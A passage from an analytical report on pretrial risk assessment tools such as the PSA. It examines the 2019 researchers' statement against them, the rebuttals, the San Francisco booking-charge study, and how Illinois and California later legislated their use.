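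The commission also objected that tools learn from biased arrest data, that many vendors keep their methods secret, and that a tool can limit a judge's discretion. It relied for evidence of racial bias on ProPublica's article about COMPAS, which it took to show that the tool overestimated Black defendants' risk. It did not mention Northpointe's reply. The objection about arrest data applies only partly in Massachusetts. The commission itself had explained that judges setting bail could use only a tool that predicted missed court dates, and such a tool does not need to predict arrests. Using arrest or conviction records as risk factors could still introduce bias.

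The existing system already had racial disparities. Among defendants for whom judges set bail, 19.1% of non-white defendants and 11.3% of white defendants had to post more than $5,000. The commission did not adjust these figures for charges or criminal records, so they do not prove discrimination, but they show why a tool's bias should be compared with that of unaided judges.

A stronger argument against a tool, made elsewhere in the report, is that Massachusetts records made it hard to tell a missed court date from another kind of default, such as an unpaid fine. A court could record a default against someone who was absent because they were in jail in another county. A tool built or validated on those records would have been predicting a mixture of poverty, paperwork and absence from court. The commission recommended better records and an evaluation of the courts' pilot of text-message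 reminders.

The commission did not mention either letter, but it heard a presentation on risk tools from Colin Doyle, a lawyer at Harvard Law School who announced the 2019 statement with Barabas and Dinakar. The 2016 figures on detention and appearance came from his slides. His presentation links the Initiative's researchers to state policy more directly than the letters do, although the commission also heard from Gina Vincent, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts, and did not credit either speaker with its conclusion.

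### Four stages of government technology

In their first year of work, Berkman Klein's staff described four stages in how governments come to rely on software such as risk tools. A developer, often a private company, builds a tool. A government office buys or licenses it. Officials use it in their work, and that use affects the public. The stages raise different legal questions. Buying a tool involves contract and procurement rules. Using it can threaten due process if defendants cannot find out how the state reached a decision, and its effects may violate equal protection if they harm one race more than others.

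The center emphasized procurement most, because the contract often determines how much a government can later inspect or change a tool. A county that agrees to keep a vendor's formula secret may be unable to test it for bias. Even with a good contract, a county that adopts the PSA still has to write its own release rules.

This scheme begins when a developer builds a tool to meet a need, which is too late for the decision Massachusetts faced. By then, someone has already decided that the need exists and that software can meet it. The commission did not get past that earlier question. Berkman Klein Center staff acknowledged that their approach was "very descriptive" and that some uses of technology might call for rethinking the purpose of the system. They pointed to HAL as an attempt to do so.

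Two of the letter's signatories, Christopher Bavitz and Kira Hessekiel, continued the work on procurement. *Assessing the Assessments* (Bavitz, Bookman and colleagues, 2018) examines Kentucky, Wisconsin, California and Pennsylvania, which had adopted risk tools early or tried to. It uses the states' experiences to develop questions for procurement officials to ask themselves and the colleagues who want a tool. California shows why the paper covers attempts as well as adoptions. According to the Massachusetts commission, California's legislature passed a law to replace cash bail with risk assessment, civil rights groups and law enforcement both objected, and by the end of 2019 a pending referendum had put the law on hold. Brief case studies of four states can identify questions a buyer might overlook, but they cannot establish how often the problems occur or whether a better contract would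 have prevented them.

### The Risk Assessment Tool Database

Officials, researchers and campaigners kept telling the center that they could not find basic facts about the tools in one place. Its staff therefore began building a database of public information on how developers designed each tool, where courts used it, and what judges had ruled in disputes about it. They spent months choosing the variables with researchers and advocates. In most cases the database would not include the tools themselves, so users could compare documentation but could not run a defendant's details through a formula.

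The work had already shown that many government programmes using algorithms had poorly defined goals and only vague plans for measuring success. This matters for validation because nobody can check whether a tool has worked without knowing what it was for.

The Berkman Klein Center planned to launch the database at the end of summer 2018. Its undated project page, also called *Algorithms and Justice*, describes the database as still in development. Neither account gives a launch date, a list of fields or the number of tools, so the database's eventual size and upkeep are uncertain.

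*Mapping Pretrial Injustice*, a similar project by the campaign groups Movement Alliance Project and MediaJustice, is better documented. It covers only pretrial tools and is organised by place, with more than 300 state and local jurisdictions. Because one state can include many counties, these cover more than 1,000 counties in 46 states and the District of Columbia, according to The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration*. The groups emailed over 530 people in state and county government, interviewed officials in some jurisdictions, and filled gaps from public documents. The groups want to end pretrial detention and built the database to help local campaigns, whereas Berkman Klein wanted to inform governments that were considering a tool.

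Each entry in Movement Alliance Project and MediaJustice's *Interview results* database lists the tool, its developer, the factors it weighs, how it reports scores and how it defines recidivism. No tool in the database uses race as an explicit factor, but the two organizations found that the tool used in many Maryland counties and the one in Washington, D.C. both refer to citizenship.

Entries can also include the area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy. It is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who did not, counting ties as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The invented county's tool gets 0.66. This number does not depend on where the county draws its line for high risk, and it does not measure whether the predicted percentages are right. Local validation could check those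 percentages, but The Appeal reports that few counties monitor whether their tools work as intended.

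## The 2019 statement on technical flaws

In the summer of 2019, some of the researchers who had asked Massachusetts to study risk tools before adopting one began telling governments not to use them. They gave their reasons in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues, 2019), a short statement with a covering letter for each recipient. The copy they sent to an Illinois court commission on 30 June has 18 signatures. When Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle announced the statement on the Media Lab's website, it had 27 signatories, from MIT, Harvard, Princeton, NYU, Berkeley and Columbia.

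The statement does not name its drafters, but the same three defended it in a New York Times opinion article on 17 July. The Illinois signatories also include Ito, Zittrain, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, and Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Martha Minow, a director of the Berkman Klein Center like Zittrain, was among the 27. The Illinois signatories wrote in their personal capacities, though both of the Initiative's anchor institutions publicised the statement.

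Four of the 11 people who signed the 2017 letter also signed the Illinois copy: Barabas, Dinakar, Ito and Zittrain. In 2017 they had accepted that tools "may have a place" if the state met certain conditions. In 2019 they wrote that the technical problems "cannot be resolved" and recommended "turning to other reforms", without naming any. The statement does not mention the earlier letter or explain the change.

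HAL was already close to the 2019 statement's position in 2018. It published its case against prediction that February, and in July it joined more than 100 organisations in a civil rights statement, which Route Fifty reported in *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018). The statement, published in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, urged courts to release most defendants without using the tools. It also set rules for places that kept them, including independent validation and a ban on recommending detention. The 2019 statement left out these rules. Other critics still preferred to set conditions for using the tools. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* lists ten "largely unfulfilled requirements" for governments to address before using them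 further.

### Predicting the wrong outcome

A judge deciding on release has to consider whether the defendant will flee or seriously harm someone. The statement objects that the tools measure something broader. Many give a single score for "pretrial failure", which combines missed court dates with new arrests. The 2017 letter had also opposed combining them. Separate scores for each can also be too broad. Colorado's tool, for example, defined a risk to public safety as any new criminal filing, including one from a traffic stop.

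The main reply appeared on the legal news site Law360 two days after the New York Times article. In *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) point out that many tools, including the PSA, assess flight and danger separately. They also correct the statement's claim that most tools are proprietary, since the scoring for the PSA and most other pretrial tools is public. On new arrests, they fault how researchers study the tools rather than the tools themselves, and suggest testing predictions against other measures.

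Their defence of the PSA is only partly right, because its failure-to-appear score counts forgotten hearings as well as flight. Their point about arrests is weaker, because developers use arrests to choose a tool's factors and set its points as well as to check the finished tool. Developers could build a new tool around serious violence alone, but such a narrow outcome is rarer, and the statement's next objection is about rare outcomes.

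### The rarity of violence

In the data behind the PSA, according to the statement, 92% of people with the violence flag had no new arrest for a violent crime. Among people without the flag, the figure was 98%. For 1,000 people of each kind, that gives:

| PSA violence flag | People | New violent arrest | No new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1,000 | 80 | 920 |
| Absent | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |

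Of the 1,000 people flagged, 920 are false positives. The signatories conclude that no tool can identify people who are more likely than not to commit a violent crime, and that a judge who sees only the word "flag" may assume the risk is much higher than it is. They cite an experiment by Krauss and colleagues in which participants guessed that people labeled "moderate-high" reoffend at more than twice the true rate.

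Desmarais and colleagues answer that the tools estimate relative risk, not absolute risk, so researchers judge them by how well they rank people. By that standard the flag is informative, because police arrested flagged people for violence at four times the rate of people who were not flagged.

Whether a fourfold difference is enough depends on how the judge uses it. It could help a court decide whose case needs a full hearing soonest, but jailing people is harder to justify. Even if detention prevented all 80 of those violent arrests, for each one prevented the court would jail 11.5 people who would not have been arrested for a violent crime. In the earlier formula, an 8% risk justifies detention only if *w* is below about 0.087, which means jailing one such person is less than a tenth as bad as one violent arrest. Some people may accept that trade, but an 8% chance is hard to describe as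 clear and convincing evidence of danger.

The equal rows also hide how much violence the flag misses. Suppose a county flags 1,000 of 10,000 defendants and releases everyone. At the PSA's rates, police would later arrest 80 flagged people and 180 unflagged people for violence. More than two-thirds of those arrested for violence would be unflagged.

The signatories go too far when they write that tools "calibrated to be as accurate as possible" would predict that every person was unlikely to commit a violent crime. In the invented county, flagging nobody would be right for 97.4% of defendants, while the PSA's flag would be right for 89%. But this measure gives equal weight to a missed violent crime and an unnecessary flag, which would make almost any warning about a rare event pointless. The signatories also confuse accuracy with calibration, since a tool that reported risks of 8% and 2%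 could be perfectly calibrated.

Reporting those percentages to judges would deal with much of the problem of misleading labels. The Leadership Conference had already proposed something similar, that tools report the chance of success after release. Judges could then see how small the difference is between the two groups, which have a 92% and a 98% chance of avoiding a violent arrest.

Changing the wording, however, does not make violence easier to predict. In *The Present and Future of AI in Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Chouldechova and Lum (2020) doubt that artificial intelligence will do much better than existing tools, because new arrests and missed court dates are inherently uncertain. A large improvement would probably require strong risk factors that nobody has yet found. The same uncertainty limits judges' forecasts, which the 2019 statement does not compare with the tools'.

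### Overlapping estimates

The signatories also argue that a tool cannot distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. Citing a 2013 paper by the psychologists Stephen Hart and David Cooke, they say that predictions for individuals are reliable only within very wide ranges, such as 20% to 60%. They reason that if nearly everyone's range overlaps with everyone else's, nobody can separate high risks from low ones. They add that there is currently "no statistical remedy".

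Hart and Cooke had built a tool from the records of 90 male sex offenders and calculated a margin of error for each man's estimated risk. The statisticians Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid examined this line of argument in 2015 and found it seriously mistaken. Part of the trouble is easy to see with the PSA's percentages. If researchers observe an outcome in a share *p* of *n* people, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the underlying risk is

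*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

| People observed in each group (invented) | Interval for flagged group | Interval for unflagged group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7% to 13.3% | 0% to 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 7.5% to 8.5% | 1.7% to 2.3% |

The intervals overlap with 100 people in each group but are far apart with 10,000, even though the flag predicts violence no better. Wide intervals from 90 men are therefore little evidence about a tool whose developers had 746,525 cases.

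The flagged group's 8% is still only an average, and it may combine people at 2% with people at 30%. More records of the same nine facts would not show who is in which group. But a group average can still be informative, and the statement's own figures of 92% and 98% show that the flag separates a higher-risk group from a lower-risk one. This is the weakest of the statement's four arguments.

### Distorted records

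The argument about data is stronger. The statement notes that fewer than half of reported violent crimes lead to an arrest, and that police arrest some people wrongly or for trivial violations. Race also affects who enters the records. In one study the statement cites, Black people were 83% more likely than white people to be arrested for marijuana at age 22 and 235% more likely at 27, despite similar rates of use. Other studies found that Black defendants faced harsher charges and received more convictions and prison sentences than comparable white defendants. A tool trained on these records will overestimate the risk that Black defendants pose.

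Desmarais and colleagues reply that most tools, including the PSA, do not rely on arrest records. They add that the PSA does consider convictions, but so do judges without a score, who can also see the defendant's race. The claim about arrest records is misleading. The PSA does not count past arrests, but its developers set its points to predict new arrests, and it counts pending charges, which usually begin with an arrest. The comparison with judges is more persuasive, because the signatories give no evidence that a judge reading the same criminal record would be less biased by it.

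The marijuana figures are also more relevant to the PSA's score for any new arrest than to its violence flag, because police have more choice about whom to search for drugs than about whether to respond when a victim reports an assault.

To correct arrest data for biased policing, a developer would need to know how much crime each group actually commits, which the data cannot show. The Leadership Conference had suggested "corrective weights" to counteract over-policing. The 2019 signatories dismiss attempts to even out a tool's results afterwards, because these leave the distorted records in place. The Leadership Conference also suggested that tools need not forecast arrests at all. This would remove the bias in the outcome being predicted but, as in Massachusetts, not necessarily the bias in the risk factors.

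### How booking charges change a recommendation

Booking charges in San Francisco are one kind of questionable record, because police choose them with almost no oversight when they book someone into the county jail. Staff run the PSA within 24 hours, but the district attorney takes about 48 hours to decide which charges to file. In *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) tested how often booking charges that did not end in a conviction led to a stricter recommendation.

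The San Francisco Public Defender's Office gave the researchers 2,450 scanned PSA forms from a pilot in 2016 and 2017. After removing duplicates and matching the forms to court records, they had 1,916 cases, and the courts had resolved every charge in 88.3% of them. The researchers wrote code that reproduced the city's final recommendation 97.4% of the time. They then ran each resolved case through the code twice, once with the booking charges and once with only the charges that led to a conviction.

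| Share of cases with each result | Booking charges | Conviction charges only |
|---|---|---|
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |
| Automatic recommendation against release | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Recommendation raised by one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |

Using the booking charges made the recommendation stricter in 27.4% of cases. The results by race were less simple than the 2019 statement might suggest. Charges without a conviction produced a violence flag for 14.5% of Black defendants and 8.2% of others, but they made the final recommendation stricter for almost equal shares, 27.2% and 27.5%. Black defendants were more likely to have a recommendation at or near the strictest level before the charge was considered, so there was less room to make the recommendation stricter. A judge could still see the flag on the form, and Lum and colleagues had no data on what judges then decided.

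Much of the effect came from local policy. The booking charge affects the PSA's violence flag but not its failure-to-appear or new-arrest scores. It also triggered San Francisco's own rules, such as an automatic recommendation against release for anyone booked for robbery. The California Policy Lab's *Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco* explains that the courts, the sheriff, the district attorney and others wrote these rules. These groups could change the rules without changing the formula. Lum and colleagues also suggest tracking how often officers choose the more serious of two similar charges, since an officer could inflate a charge to keep someone in jail.

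Convictions are an imperfect standard for deciding which charges were justified. A charge can look unfounded because the defendant pleaded guilty in another case as part of a deal, and an inflated charge can look sound because the defendant pleaded guilty to get out of jail. The sample covers only clients of one city's public defender's office, where one of the researchers, Chesa Boudin, had worked. By publication he was the city's newly elected district attorney, according to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2020), where his two co-authors worked.

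The Initiative had also funded the group's research on pretrial tools, but its link to this study is unconfirmed. HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* lists the study among related publications. It credits the MacArthur, Ford and Open Society foundations with supporting the work and does not mention the Initiative.

### Illinois

The Illinois Supreme Court's pretrial commission received the statement as a public comment. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *Impacted People, Community Groups, Policy Organizations and Elected Officials Call for Illinois* lists the statement alongside letters from the American Civil Liberties Union, Human Rights Watch, the Leadership Conference and Doyle's programme at Harvard Law School. According to the Illinois Courts, the commission incorporated the written comments and testimony into its final report of April 2020. This applied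 to every submission, including ones that disagreed with each other, so it does not show that the commission accepted the statement.

Illinois's later bail law did not follow the researchers' advice. The Pretrial Fairness Act abolished cash bail in 2023, but courts may still use a "regularly validated risk assessment tool" when setting release conditions, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Determining the amount of bail and conditions of release*. The defence must receive the scoring system and can challenge the tool's validity. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *Key Accomplishments of the Pretrial Fairness Act* (2023) adds that a score cannot be the only basis for jailing someone before trial.

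These limits are much closer to the 2017 Massachusetts letter than to the 2019 statement. But they also resemble the civil rights groups' 2018 rules on validation and the right to challenge a score, and the Leadership Conference had written to the commission too. The similarity to the 2017 letter therefore does not show that the Initiative's researchers influenced the law.

The state Supreme Court may establish a statewide tool, and the definition in FindLaw's *Statewide risk-assessment tool* requires an instrument that "demonstrates reduced instances" of missed court dates or prevents future crime. Read literally, this clause would require a developer to show that using the tool changes outcomes, not just that it predicts them accurately, which is unexpectedly close to HAL's thinking. Dane County's trial of the PSA illustrates how such a test might work.

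### California and Missouri

The researchers also submitted the statement to California, Los Angeles and Missouri. The Berkman Klein Center lists the three submissions but no replies, and no evidence connects the statement to a decision in Missouri.

In November 2020, about 56% of California voters rejected Proposition 25, which would have put into effect the 2018 law replacing cash bail with risk assessment. The cause of the result is unclear. The bail industry had led the effort to force the referendum, but the law also had other opponents. The vote kept cash bail, which the statement's signatories had not defended.

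It did not remove the tools either. California, like Illinois, accepted risk assessment and added conditions. In 2019 its legislature had set up two-year court pilots, and according to Los Angeles County (2021), one of the pilots' goals was to "expand the use and validation" of tools that publish their factors and weights. Another law that year required pretrial agencies to validate, by July 2021, any tool they used.

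### New opponents and old ones

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a national reform organisation that had promoted risk assessment for years, made the clearest reversal. It announced its opposition in 2020 and later gave two main reasons. It had become more committed to racial equity and believed that the tools did not deal with bias in the system, and it had concluded from research that the tools could not do what their supporters promised. The institute objected that the tools classify people as risky even when they are likely to succeed, and that nobody had proved a connection between scores, particular release conditions and success before trial.

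The first of these objections matches the 2019 statement, and the second is close to HAL's earlier paper. The institute changed its position within about a year of the statement, which could plausibly have influenced the change. But civil rights groups had been making similar arguments since 2018, and the institute referred to research in general when explaining why it changed its position.

People with very different aims also found the statement useful. In October 2019 a Texas blog published *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments; 27 Leading Researchers Raise Grave Concerns*, which quotes the statement approvingly as a warning to California and Missouri. The blog also published a post titled "The Cost of Bail Reform was My Daughter's Life". Because the signatories rejected risk tools without specifying what should replace them, a defender of cash bail could repeat their conclusion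 unchanged.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Risk assessment tools remained in use after these defeats. In its article on pretrial tools, which cites work from 2025, HRDAG writes that "many jurisdictions" use them but does not say how many. The campaign groups' database of pretrial tools dates from about 2020, so it cannot show whether use has since grown or shrunk. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5249* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would require a state board to collect data that includes which validated tools are in use.
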